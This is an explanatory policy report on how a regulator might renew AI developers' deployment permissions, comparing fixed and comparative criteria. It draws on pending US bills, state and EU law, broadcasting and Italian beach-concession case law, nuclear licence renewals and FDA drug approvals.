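# Comparative and fixed criteria for renewing an AI developer's permission to deploy models

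## Deployment permission, renewal and the tests a regulator can apply

A deployment permission is a regulator's authorisation for an AI developer to offer a model, or a class of models, to users. Renewal is the regulator's decision, at the end of a limited-term permission, on whether the licensee (the company that holds the permission) may keep it.

Governments have long renewed permits in other industries. In the United States, television stations, hydropower dams and nuclear reactors operate on licences that expire, and pesticides stay on sale subject to periodic review. Regulators in these fields have differed on whether renewal should depend only on the licensee's own conduct or also on what its competitors offer, promise or achieve. The same question now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. No frontier AI regulator has a record of deciding such renewals,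 so most of the evidence comes from the older industries.

### What renewal adds to a first grant

When a permission comes up for renewal, the regulator knows more than it did when it granted the permission, and it has more to lose from a mistake.

A regulator knows more at renewal than at a first grant, when it has test results and plans, because the licensee now has a record. It can look at incidents in actual use, how quickly the licensee reported them, and whether pre-release tests predicted them. But most of the AI models behind that record will have left the market by the time the regulator reads it, so the record is better evidence about the developer's habits than about the model it now wants to sell.

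A licensee has spent money on data centres, staff and customers in the expectation of keeping its permission. Losing the permission would therefore cost it more than failing to get one in the first place, which gives the regulator leverage over its behaviour during the term. But a company that thinks it may lose its permission however well it behaves has reason to spend less on anything that pays back slowly, including some safety work. Past spending is not itself a reason to renew, because a regulator that counted it in the licensee's favour would be protecting whichever company had spent the most.

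When a regulator refuses to renew a developer's permission, hospitals, software firms and private users have to switch to something else, which may be worse, whereas refusing a newcomer leaves them with what they already use. But wrongly approving a renewal can also do more harm, because a dangerous model with a hundred million users can do more damage than the same model with none. Users' dependence is therefore a reason to decide carefully and to allow a transition period after a refusal, but not obviously a reason to be lenient.

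### Licensing the developer or licensing the model

A regulator can license the developer for a term or license each model separately, and this choice largely determines whether renewal ever comes up. Developers now replace their models within months. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a two-year developer licence covers six models before the regulator has to decide on renewal. When each model needs its own licence, most licences end because the old model is no longer wanted, and the regulator keeps making first grants instead of renewals. It can then consider the developer's record only if the rules for first grants allow it.

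The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, argued for regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, rather than the models themselves. Rules that cover models based on a feature such as the computing power used in training may soon go out of date, and letting a regulator update the criteria may not solve the problem, because choosing new criteria is difficult too. The Endowment cites finance and insurance as precedents, where risky products change quickly and American regulators supervise the firm. A 2023 Senate framework published by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal would likewise have licensed companies. To hold a licence, a developer would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

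The American AI Security Act, a bill that Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would apply to individual models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. Assuming a model has a commercial life of four months, a full 60-day review would last half that time, which may be why the bill has a default in the developer's favour.

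The sensible arrangement is probably to license the developer for a fixed term, with a quicker check on each major model during that term. If a regulator licenses only the developer, it can find a year into the term that a new model is far more dangerous than anything it reviewed. Licensing only models means starting afresh every few months and gives the regulator little control over the company's general conduct.

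Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require an AI company to hold a federal charter, with reapproval every ten years, and to get separate federal approval for high-risk systems before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Ten years is very long for this industry. A developer that released a model every four months would release thirty in one charter term. Still, renewal under this arrangement is clearly a decision about the developer, and the models it released during the term supply much of the evidence.

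### The fixed standard, and an example file

The simplest test at renewal is a fixed standard, also called an absolute or non-comparative criterion, which the applicant passes or fails regardless of what its rivals do. The standard may be a number, such as a maximum failure rate in testing, or a required practice, such as the incident-reporting programme in the 2023 Senate framework.

A criterion is comparative if its result depends on what other developers offer, promise or achieve, and fixed if it does not. A regulator can tighten the threshold of a fixed criterion from one term to the next because models have become more capable or because it has learned that the old threshold was too loose. If it tightens the threshold because a competitor did better, it has introduced a comparative criterion.

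Suppose a regulator's standard allows at most 2.0 severe failures per 1,000 test runs. A severe failure is a run in which the model does something on the regulator's list of grave harms, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into a computer system. Licensee A's permission is up for renewal, and the regulator also has figures for three other developers.

| Developer | Position | Severe failures per 1,000 test runs |
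|---|---|---|
| A | Licensee, up for renewal | 1.6 |
| B | Licensee | 0.9 |
| C | Newcomer with no record | 0.5 (a promise) |
| D | Available to users, but outside the regulator's reach | 6.0 |

D's developer might, for instance, be abroad and offer its model as a free download.

Under the fixed standard alone, A keeps its permission because it is under the limit by 0.4, and the other three rows of the table are irrelevant. Many people will find that unsatisfying, because A's model fails nearly twice as often as B's and the regulator has to ignore B's figure despite having it.

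### Four uses of rivals

Bringing the other developers into the decision can mean several quite different things, and the word "comparative" covers all of them.

Rivals may be contestants, which means that they apply for the permission that A holds and the regulator picks one applicant. A contest makes sense only if the applications are mutually exclusive, meaning that granting one rules out granting the other. Broadcasting had such cases because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, and US regulators spent decades hearing challengers at renewal time. In the example, A would have to defend its 1.6 against C's untested 0.5, and against B's 0.9 if B also applied.

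Under a benchmark standard, the regulator uses the best performers' results to set a number that every licensee must meet. If it set the number at B's 0.9, A would have to cut its failures by about 44%. But A, B and C could all hold permissions if they all met the number, so nobody would be trying to take A's place. Once the regulator has published the number, developers can treat it much like a fixed standard, because the regulator made the comparison when setting it.

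A regulator might also refuse A, even though it has met the standard, because its users could avoid a risk by switching to B. This reason can apply even if nobody else has applied for A's permission. B's 0.9 matters here only if B can serve A's users, and C's promise doesn't matter until C has a product.

D comes into the decision from the other side, because here it is the licensee that wants the comparison. Suppose A's rate had been 2.5, over the limit. A could argue that its users will go to D if the regulator refuses renewal, and that 2.5 is a good deal better than 6.0. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, as opposed to the total risk it poses. Some AI developers have written versions of it into their safety frameworks, the published policies in which they set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. (A safeguard is any measure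 that lowers a model's risk, such as a misuse filter, a limit on who gets access, or protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.)

"B is safer than A" could be a reason to give B the permission, to tighten the standard for everyone, or to take A's model off the market. People confuse these uses because the statement sounds like a single reason. A regulator that gives only this statement in its decision hasn't yet justified any of the three actions.

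A regulator can quickly tell which argument is being made by imagining that every rival leaves the market. In a contest, A would then need only to meet whatever minimum applied. Under a benchmark standard, A would still have to reach 0.9 unless the regulator revised the number. A refusal based on a safer alternative would lose its basis. A's excuse at 2.5 would also fail, because its users could no longer move to D.

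To compare applicants, the regulator has to forecast what each will do over the coming term, while to apply fixed criteria it needs measurements that mean the same thing across companies. The case for refusing a developer because a competitor is better, or excusing it because a competitor is worse, depends on where the developer's users would go if it were refused, which test results can't establish.

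### The law in December 2026

Hardly any systems for granting and renewing deployment permission exist yet for frontier AI. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on the indicator for deployment control.

In the United States, federal review before release is formally voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental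 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials may in practice have gone further. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's handling of model releases in 2026 amounts to government approval.

Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) also signed a voluntary accord with the administration in September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

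In September, Sens. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger measure, a bill that would put a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a developer could challenge the block in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

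Newer proposals have since overtaken that draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models:

- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing regime for advanced models, with approval before each release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government-set safety standards. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.
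- Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) shows, the new regulator would license the outside organisations that verify developers' work.

MONITOR is the closest of the three to a deployment permission, but it attaches the permission to the model, so renewal would seldom arise. Jayapal's charter does include renewal, but it is the least developed of these proposals. It is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill, and it does not define "AI company". Congress itself would also have to approve the right to operate for companies worth $1 billion or more. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that any AI law would be hard to pass because Congress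 legislates slowly and President Trump is hostile to anything that could hinder the industry.

California, New York and Illinois have binding laws. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, all three cover models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois adds annual independent audits for large developers from 1 January 2028. These are duties to disclose, and a developer that has met them doesn't have to wait for a regulator's approval. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law: the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, gives public bodies the means to verify their claims, and collects evidence for later policy.

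Illinois has one slightly comparative requirement. A large developer's framework must document how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so competitors' practices can influence what the state expects. This is much weaker than a standard that sets a numerical benchmark.

New York has the closest thing to a renewable permission. Section 1428 of its General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its required share. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and also when the model's ownership changes. The permission is time-limited, like a term licence, but its basic conditions are a filing and a payment, and neither involves a finding that the developer's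 models are safe. The office that receives the statements decides what information they must contain, so it could demand more. To turn the filing into a licence, it would also need the power to reject a developer whose information was complete but whose models were too dangerous. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the first routine renewals should fall in 2029.

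The European and Chinese rules are older. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* dates the EU AI Act's entry into force to 1 August 2024 and the start of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services to 15 August 2023. The EU Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models. A provider whose model is trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can later require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

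The EU Act does provide for renewable certificates, but for a different class of product. Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from an independent assessment body. Under Article 44 of the text the EU adopted in 2024, a certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider can apply to extend it after a reassessment. The assessors check the system against the Act's own requirements, so renewal depends on a fixed standard.

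China's Measures apply to generative AI services for the public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator has treated the filing as an approval before public launch, but the Measures set no expiry date for it and so don't require providers to renew it.

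## Deciding whether permissions are limited in number

Before choosing its criteria for renewal, a regulator has to settle whether it can grant every application that meets the standard. If it can, a current holder can keep its permission and a new applicant can get one too. The regulator has to choose between them only if their applications are mutually exclusive.

### Why the Supreme Court required joint hearings

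The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945). In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to build a radio station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilocycles. Two months later Ashbacker Radio applied to move its Muskegon station to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". In June it granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, scheduled a hearing on Ashbacker's.

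The Communications Act let the FCC grant an application without a hearing if the grant would serve the public interest, but gave applicants a right to a hearing before a refusal. The FCC argued that it had respected this right because it hadn't refused Ashbacker anything yet. The Court disagreed. One issue for Ashbacker's hearing was how much its station would interfere with Fetzer's, and the FCC had already answered that. Ashbacker could now win only by persuading the FCC to take back Fetzer's permit, which is much harder than competing for a free frequency. The Court reasoned that if one grant effectively rules out the other, the loser's right to a hearing becomes "an empty thing". The FCC had to hear both applicants before granting either application.

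Justice Frankfurter dissented. He presumed that the FCC had examined both applications, found Fetzer's clearly in the public interest, and found nothing in Ashbacker's that justified making Fetzer wait. He argued that an agency that exists to serve the public should be free to choose its own procedure. This is a fair point where delay is harmful, and the majority didn't quite reject it, but observed that the FCC had made no finding of urgency. The point is weaker at renewal, because the regulator can let the licensee continue operating until it decides.

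The ruling extends naturally to renewals. Broadcasting licences then lasted at most three years, and the Act subjected renewals to the same considerations as first applications, so a challenger who wanted a licensee's frequency could also claim a joint hearing.

The Court's decision was narrow, however. It enforced a right to a hearing that Congress had written into one statute, and an AI law that gave applicants no hearing before refusal would not create the same duty. The Court also did not say how the FCC should choose between applicants. When permissions are scarce, a regulator has to refuse someone, but in principle it could choose by lottery or auction instead of comparing merits. The Court also noted that the FCC had no deadline for filing competing applications. Without one, a regulator can never be sure that it has received them all.

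### The European rule on scarcity

European law draws the same line. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually called the Services Directive, an authority must grant a permission as soon as it has established that the applicant meets the conditions. Article 11 says that the permission should have no end date, with three exceptions:

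- It renews automatically, or depends only on the holder's continuing to meet the requirements.
- An overriding public-interest reason limits the number of permissions.
- An overriding public-interest reason justifies a limited term.

Article 12 covers the narrower case in which the number of permissions is limited because natural resources or technical capacity are scarce. The authority must then run an open and impartial selection and grant the permission for a limited period. It may not renew the permission automatically or give the outgoing holder any other advantage.

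The first exception in Article 11 describes renewal under a fixed standard, and Article 12 describes a contest. There is a gap between them that matters for AI. If a legislature capped the number of AI developers for reasons of public safety, the cap would belong under the second exception in Article 11. The ban on favouring the outgoing holder is in Article 12, which on its wording covers only natural and technical scarcity. A legislature that borrowed these rules for AI would have to extend the ban to its own caps if it wanted newcomers to have an equal chance. (It would be borrowing them as a model. The Directive's rules on permissions give way where another EU instrument governs the matter, as an EU licensing law for AI presumably would.)

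Most of the litigation over Article 12 concerns Italian beaches, where businesses hold concessions to run bathing establishments on state-owned land. Italy repeatedly extended these concessions by law, first to 2012, then to 2015, 2020 and 2033. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the extension to 2020 in *Promoimpresa*. Its press release on the judgment, *EU law precludes concessions for the exercise of tourist and leisure-orientated business* (2016), states that automatic extension is unlawful if the beaches are scarce, and that national courts must determine whether they are. A state may consider holders' need to recover their investments when it designs the selection, but it can't use that need to justify automatic renewal if it held no selection when it first granted the concessions. The first AI permissions would probably go to companies already in the market, without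 a contest, so the same objection could arise at their first renewal if the number of permissions were limited.

The 2033 extension came before the Court in a case involving the town of Ginosa, in Puglia, which argued that its coast had plenty of other free areas. In *Autorita Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (Commune de Ginosa)* (2023), the Court said that a state may assess scarcity nationally, town by town, or by combining the two, provided that its criteria are objective, non-discriminatory, transparent and proportionate. It also held that town councils must apply Article 12 themselves and disregard national laws that conflict with it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Concessions authorising the exploitation of Italian beaches may not be renewed automatically*, 2023).

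That left Italy little to gain from passing further extensions, so the argument moved to whether beaches are scarce. The government told Brussels that concessions took up only 33% of the coast. According to ABC News' *Long-running battle over lucrative beach concessions between Italy and EU*, EU representatives replied that the government had counted 11,000 kilometres of coastline, including rocky shores and places where nobody can swim. Operators have a lot at stake. Il Foglio's *Gualtieri’s change of tack on the beaches* (2026), which favours tenders, reports that in 2021 the average establishment paid the state about €15,000 and had a turnover of €260,000.

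Both sides claimed that the Court's order of 10 July 2026 supported them. The Court repeated that Article 12 requires a contest only where scarcity limits the number of concessions, and that national authorities assess scarcity, subject to review by national courts, according to CityNow's *Concessioni balneari, la Corte Ue* (2026). Brothers of Italy, the prime minister's party, welcomed the order as a possible turning point. imgpress' *Spiagge e balneari. Corte Ue ribadisce necessità gare di appalto* (2026) pointed out that the Court had used a procedure reserved for questions that settled case law already answers. The order seems to have changed nothing, because scarcity was already a condition for requiring a contest.

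In November the Italian cabinet approved a decree creating a board in the prime minister's office whose findings on scarcity would be the only ones that count. Cavalli (2026), in *Balneari, il governo rispolvera la mappatura già bocciata dall'Ue*, criticises the decree for reviving the map that Brussels had already rejected. The Consiglio di Stato (2026), Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on 13 November that the latest extension, to September 2027, is purely technical and that towns must call tenders without delay. According to Living Cesenatico's *Legacoop Romagna sui balneari* (2026), a cooperatives' association found that only 87 of more than 600 coastal towns had begun some kind of procedure.

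Twenty years after the Directive, Italy is still arguing about the first step. An AI regulator could get stuck there too. For example, whether computing power is scarce depends on whether the regulator counts the world's supply or one country's, and each developer will prefer the count that suits it. The regulator should choose the method and say who will apply it before any permission is close to expiring.

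### Which industries have a limited number of permissions

Dam sites are physically limited, like radio frequencies, because two dams can't occupy the same stretch of river. A city could physically have twenty casinos, so casino applications exclude one another only because a legislature has capped the number. Authorities have also awarded betting licences by public contest, as in the 2016 case that Sanchez-Graells discusses in *ECJ confirms that procurement rules do not apply to licences or authorisations*.

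Permissions for drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors don't have to be limited in number. A regulator that approves one drug for high blood pressure can still approve another, and an aviation regulator can certify any number of aircraft designs. A reactor occupies a site, but a rival can propose a different site, and the safety case for one reactor doesn't normally depend on refusing another.

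Physical scarcity doesn't by itself create a legal duty to hold a competition for permissions. In Adnkronos' *Assobalneari Italia non chiede deroghe o privilegi*, an Italian beach operators' association cites a Court of Justice judgment of 3 September 2026 that puts small hydropower concessions outside the Services Directive because generating electricity counts as producing a good. Dam sites are still scarce, but any duty to let rivals compete for them has to come from another law.

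A deployment permission for AI looks much more like a drug approval than a radio frequency license. If the regulator lets C offer its model, A may lose customers, but A can keep operating. A's renewal and C's application would exclude each other only if some further condition applied.

### Legal caps and rationed computing power

The simplest addition is a legal cap on the number of frontier developers. Suppose the cap is two and A and B hold the permissions. C must wait until one of them comes up for renewal, then challenge that developer. If B's term ends first, B risks losing its permission to C, even though B's model has fewer severe failures than A's.

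A regulator can avoid this by making all the permissions expire on the same day and choosing the best two of the three applicants. Mondaq reports that Italy gave a similar reason for extending its bingo concessions by law: it wanted to align their dates and award them all together. Operators had to accept the extension and pay a monthly fee to take part in the later awards. A regulator can align the dates more easily when it grants the first permissions.

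Rationing computing power could have the same effect as capping permissions, but only if a government did it. As long as chips and electricity are merely expensive, developers bid for them and the regulator can license everyone who qualifies. If the government allotted a fixed supply, a grant to C might use up what A needed. The regulator could still give each of them less, which it can't do with two stations that need the same frequency. And because it would be rationing the means of training and running models, it might be able to hold a contest for computing power and leave deployment permissions unlimited.

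### A ceiling on total risk

The most interesting case is a ceiling on the risk from all licensed developers together, because here the scarcity comes from safety itself. Suppose the regulator wants the chance of a catastrophe caused by their models to stay at or below 1% a year. A, B and C would each cause one with a probability of 0.4% a year, and these risks are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one developer makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that *n* such developers all get through the year safely is 0.996<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

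1 − (1 − 0.004)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This comes to about 0.80% for two developers and about 1.20% for three. The regulator can license any two of them but not all three. If B keeps its permission, A's renewal and C's application are mutually exclusive in the sense of *Ashbacker*, even though each is acceptable on its own.

The exclusion is less strict than with radio frequencies, because the risk ceiling doesn't fix the number of places. C could join A and B if it cut its risk to 0.20%, which would bring the total to just under 1%. Or all three could stay if each cut its risk to 0.33%. In *Ashbacker* the Court mentioned earlier cases in which "workable adjustments" might have allowed both grants, and a regulator with a risk ceiling should look for such adjustments before it holds a contest.

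If D's model adds 0.3% a year, A, B and D together come to about 1.10%, and the regulator would have to refuse A or B because of a developer it doesn't control. It could leave D out of the sum, but then the ceiling would no longer limit the risk the public faces.

Nobody can measure these risks finely enough to run such a system. A risk of 0.4% a year means an average of one catastrophe in 250 years of a developer's operation. If two developers ran for ten years without one, the regulator would learn very little, because the chance of that record is 92% if each developer's true annual risk is 0.4% and 67% if it is 2%. Small errors in the estimate also change how many developers can have permission, since the ceiling leaves room for five at 0.2% each but only one at 0.6%.

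The risks may not be independent either, because developers use similar methods and one undiscovered flaw could affect all their models at once. If the three developers always fail together, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 0.4% however many of them the regulator licenses, and the third application excludes nobody. As long as each developer's own risk stays at 0.4%, the total for three cannot exceed 1.2%, however their risks are related, so assuming independence is close to assuming the worst case. The total can go higher only if a newcomer increases the risk from the others, for instance by pushing them to release models sooner.

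Risk also may not rise with the number of developers. If most of it comes from misuse by users, and C would mainly attract people who now use A or B, then a third developer would spread the same risk over three companies, and refusing C would achieve little. Adding up risk by developer makes more sense for risks that each developer brings with it, such as the theft of its model's weights or an accident inside its own systems.

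Even a well-founded cap protects the companies already inside it. Barcelona granted one ride-hailing licence for every 30 taxi licences after protests from taxi drivers, and the Court of Justice ruled against the restriction, according to Spain in English's *EU’s Court of Justice rejects Barcelona’s ride-hailing restrictions* (2023). How much protection a cap gives depends on the renewal rule. Italy's beach operators deny that beaches are scarce because, under Article 12, scarcity would expose them to a contest. AI licensees under a cap with automatic renewal would have the opposite interest, because they would gain whenever the regulator found no room left under the ceiling. The regulator would depend heavily on those same companies for its estimates.

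Because risk is measured so poorly, a regulator should probably treat AI permissions as unlimited in number and set the strictness of the standard according to its concern about total risk. If it expected at most five developers, it could limit each to a risk of 0.2% a year and license everyone who met the limit. It would have to revise the figure if a sixth qualified. The risk estimates would be no more accurate, but an error would make the standard too strict or too loose for everyone rather than decide which company had to leave the market.

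## Judging the developer against a fixed safety standard

When the number of permissions is unlimited, a regulator can judge each developer on its own, solely by whether it meets the standard. American regulators have long taken this approach to nuclear reactor licences, which expire, and to open-ended drug approvals.

### Renewing a reactor's licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a commercial reactor for up to 40 years and can renew the licence any number of times, for up to 20 years each time. GAO's *Nuclear Reactor License Renewal* (2013), a review by Congress's auditors, describes the procedure. The owner submits evaluations of how the reactor is ageing and of the environmental effects of running it for longer. NRC staff audit the application, send the owner questions and inspect the plant. A committee of experts independent of the staff recommends a decision, and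 people whose interests could be affected can ask for a hearing. After a renewal, inspectors return to check that the owner has done what it promised. An owner that files a complete application at least five years before the licence expires can keep operating until the NRC decides.

The safety review mainly covers how the owner will manage the ageing of parts that don't move and aren't replaced on a schedule, such as pipes, cables and structural supports. It leaves out security, emergency planning and earthquakes.

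In *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions* (1995), the NRC held that its everyday regulation already keeps operating reactors acceptably safe, except possibly for ageing and a few other issues that arise only in the years added by renewal. It also held that each plant must meet its licensing basis, the requirements that apply to that plant, as strictly after renewal as before. On this view, if someone discovers a new earthquake risk in a reactor's 38th year, the NRC should deal with it that year, whether or not the owner has applied for renewal.

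The NRC has kept to this even when it looked bad. On 21 March 2011, ten days after the earthquake and tsunami that wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, it renewed the licence of Vermont Yankee. More than 40 groups and individuals asked the NRC that year to suspend renewals until it had drawn lessons from the disaster, but it renewed several more licences in the following months.

The legal test matches the narrow review. Under the eCFR's *Standards for issuance of a renewed license*, the NRC may renew if there is "reasonable assurance" that the plant will go on operating in line with its licensing basis, given what the owner is doing about ageing. The safety of other reactors doesn't come into it. (The separate environmental review does consider other ways of generating the power, as US environmental law requires.)

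Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, shows how much a fixed safety standard leaves for others to decide. In April 2026 the NRC found that the plant's two reactors could run safely and renewed their licences until 2044 and 2045. California, which decides whether it wants the power, has authorised them to run only until 2029 and 2030, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Canyon Cleared to Operate Through 2045* (2026). The state legislature would have to approve anything longer.

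Those were the 99th and 100th reactor licences the NRC had renewed (NRC, 2026). By June 2026, 25 reactors at 13 plants had a second renewal, which allows them to run for 80 years (Department of Energy, *The 80 Club*, 2026).

The NRC seems to have refused no renewals. Its *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives*, which covers first renewals up to January 2026, lists two withdrawn applications but no refusals. The owner of Crystal River 3 in Florida withdrew its application in February 2013 and permanently shut the reactor that month. Diablo Canyon's owner withdrew an application in 2018 and later applied again. Approval took less than two years for Calvert Cliffs in Maryland but more than eleven for Indian Point in New York.

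A hundred renewals without a refusal could mean the standard is too easy to meet. Linda Seeley of Mothers for Peace, which opposes Diablo Canyon, told the Santa Barbara Independent that her group had known the NRC would approve the plant even without test results on whether radiation had made materials in Unit 1 brittle. But a demanding standard could produce the same record, because owners don't have to apply, and those that do can fix problems while the NRC is still asking questions.

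The GAO found that the NRC had generally followed its own procedures in eight applications, but it didn't examine whether the reviews were any good. In 2007 the NRC's inspector general had found that staff did not consistently verify what applicants told them about operating experience, a problem the NRC had addressed by 2010. Although the record is good evidence that owners can predict the outcome, it is weak evidence that the NRC would catch an unsafe reactor.

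### Approving drugs that are no better than existing ones

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that wants to sell a new drug must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe for its intended use. The company must also provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug works. It doesn't have to show that the drug is better than those already on sale, and a trial against a placebo is often enough.

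When a placebo would be unethical because patients would go without a treatment they need, the company can test its drug against an existing one and show that it is not worse by more than a set margin. Suppose the old drug cures 10 more patients in 100 than a placebo does, and the new drug cures at most 4 fewer than the old one. The new drug then cures at least 6 more than a placebo would, assuming the old drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials. The company still has to prove only that its own drug works, and it uses the old drug to measure that.

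The FDA doesn't ignore other treatments entirely. It weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and a serious side effect is harder to justify when patients already have a safer option. Comparison also enters formally in two special cases:

- Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. FDA regulations reserve this route for drugs that offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. A drug without that advantage can still get ordinary approval on full evidence.
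- A company that develops an orphan drug, generally one for a disease affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans, gets seven years in which the FDA may not approve the same drug from another company for the same use. A rival can get past this by showing that its version is clinically superior, meaning safer, more effective or otherwise a major contribution to patient care.

For orphan drugs, Congress made the permission exclusive to reward the first company, so the FDA needed a way to compare the second company's drug with the first company's. Exclusivity made comparison necessary, as it did in broadcasting, but here Congress created the scarcity.

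Drug approvals do not expire, so the FDA has to start proceedings to withdraw one, whereas a licensee seeking renewal has to make its own case. But the FDA once did something close to a mass renewal. In 1962, Congress required drugs to be effective as well as safe, and it applied the new requirement to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone. The FDA's review of those drugs took more than twenty years and found roughly 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

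So a fixed standard can remove many established products if the legislature raises it and orders the regulator to check them again. A reactor owner seeking renewal mostly has to show that its plant will keep meeting its existing requirements. That is defensible for reactors because the NRC can impose new requirements between renewals. An AI regulator without such continuous oversight should follow the drug review and hold every licensee to the current standard at renewal.

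### What a fixed standard for AI would contain

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss "approval regulation", under which a developer must demonstrate safety before the government lets it release a model. Their examples are the NRC, the FDA and the aviation regulator. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that regulators use independent tests to decide whether a model can be deployed. If the tests don't show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

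"Acceptably safe" needs a definition before anyone can pass or fail. A workable standard would have four parts:

- A capability threshold determines which models need special treatment. One possible threshold is that the model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon.
- A required safeguard is what the developer must have in place once a model crosses the threshold, such as filters against weapons requests.
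- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that deployment is acceptably safe.
- A rule for acceptable risk tells the regulator when the argument is good enough.

Developers already apply versions of the first two parts to themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were right to act without waiting for proof of danger. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. But a company that writes its own framework chooses its own thresholds, so two companies can each pass their own tests while running quite different risks. A regulator would have to hold both to the same standard.

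In a safety case, the developer starts from the claim that its model is acceptably safe to offer and breaks it into smaller claims that someone can check. It might argue that the model can't help much with biological weapons, and that the model could help with cyberattacks but filters and account checks stop nearly all attempts. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results or attempts by outside experts to get past the filters. The regulator then looks for the weakest claim. At renewal, it can also compare the previous safety case with what happened. If the developer predicted two years ago that its filters would stop 99% of attempts, but they appear from its incident reports to have stopped 90%, the regulator should trust its next prediction less.

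The rule for acceptable risk is the least settled part. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find unresolved problems at every stage, including setting the criteria and deciding which risks to accept. They see little stable scientific consensus and find that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria at the start and later compares the results with them. A standard isn't fixed in any useful sense if a developer or regulator chooses the limit after seeing the test results.

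Even a rule with a number in it can be ambiguous. The example standard allows at most 2.0 severe failures per 1,000 test runs, and A's rate is 1.6. Suppose that figure comes from 16 failures in 10,000 runs. A model with a true rate of 2.4 would do that well by luck about one time in twenty, so the regulator can't be 95% confident that A's true rate is below 2.0. If A had 160 failures in 100,000 runs, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 1.8, and the regulator could be confident. The standard should therefore say whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the upper limit. The second version is safer, and it gives developers a reason to pay for more testing. (How far a failure rate in tests can stand in for the real risk to the public is a separate and harder problem.)

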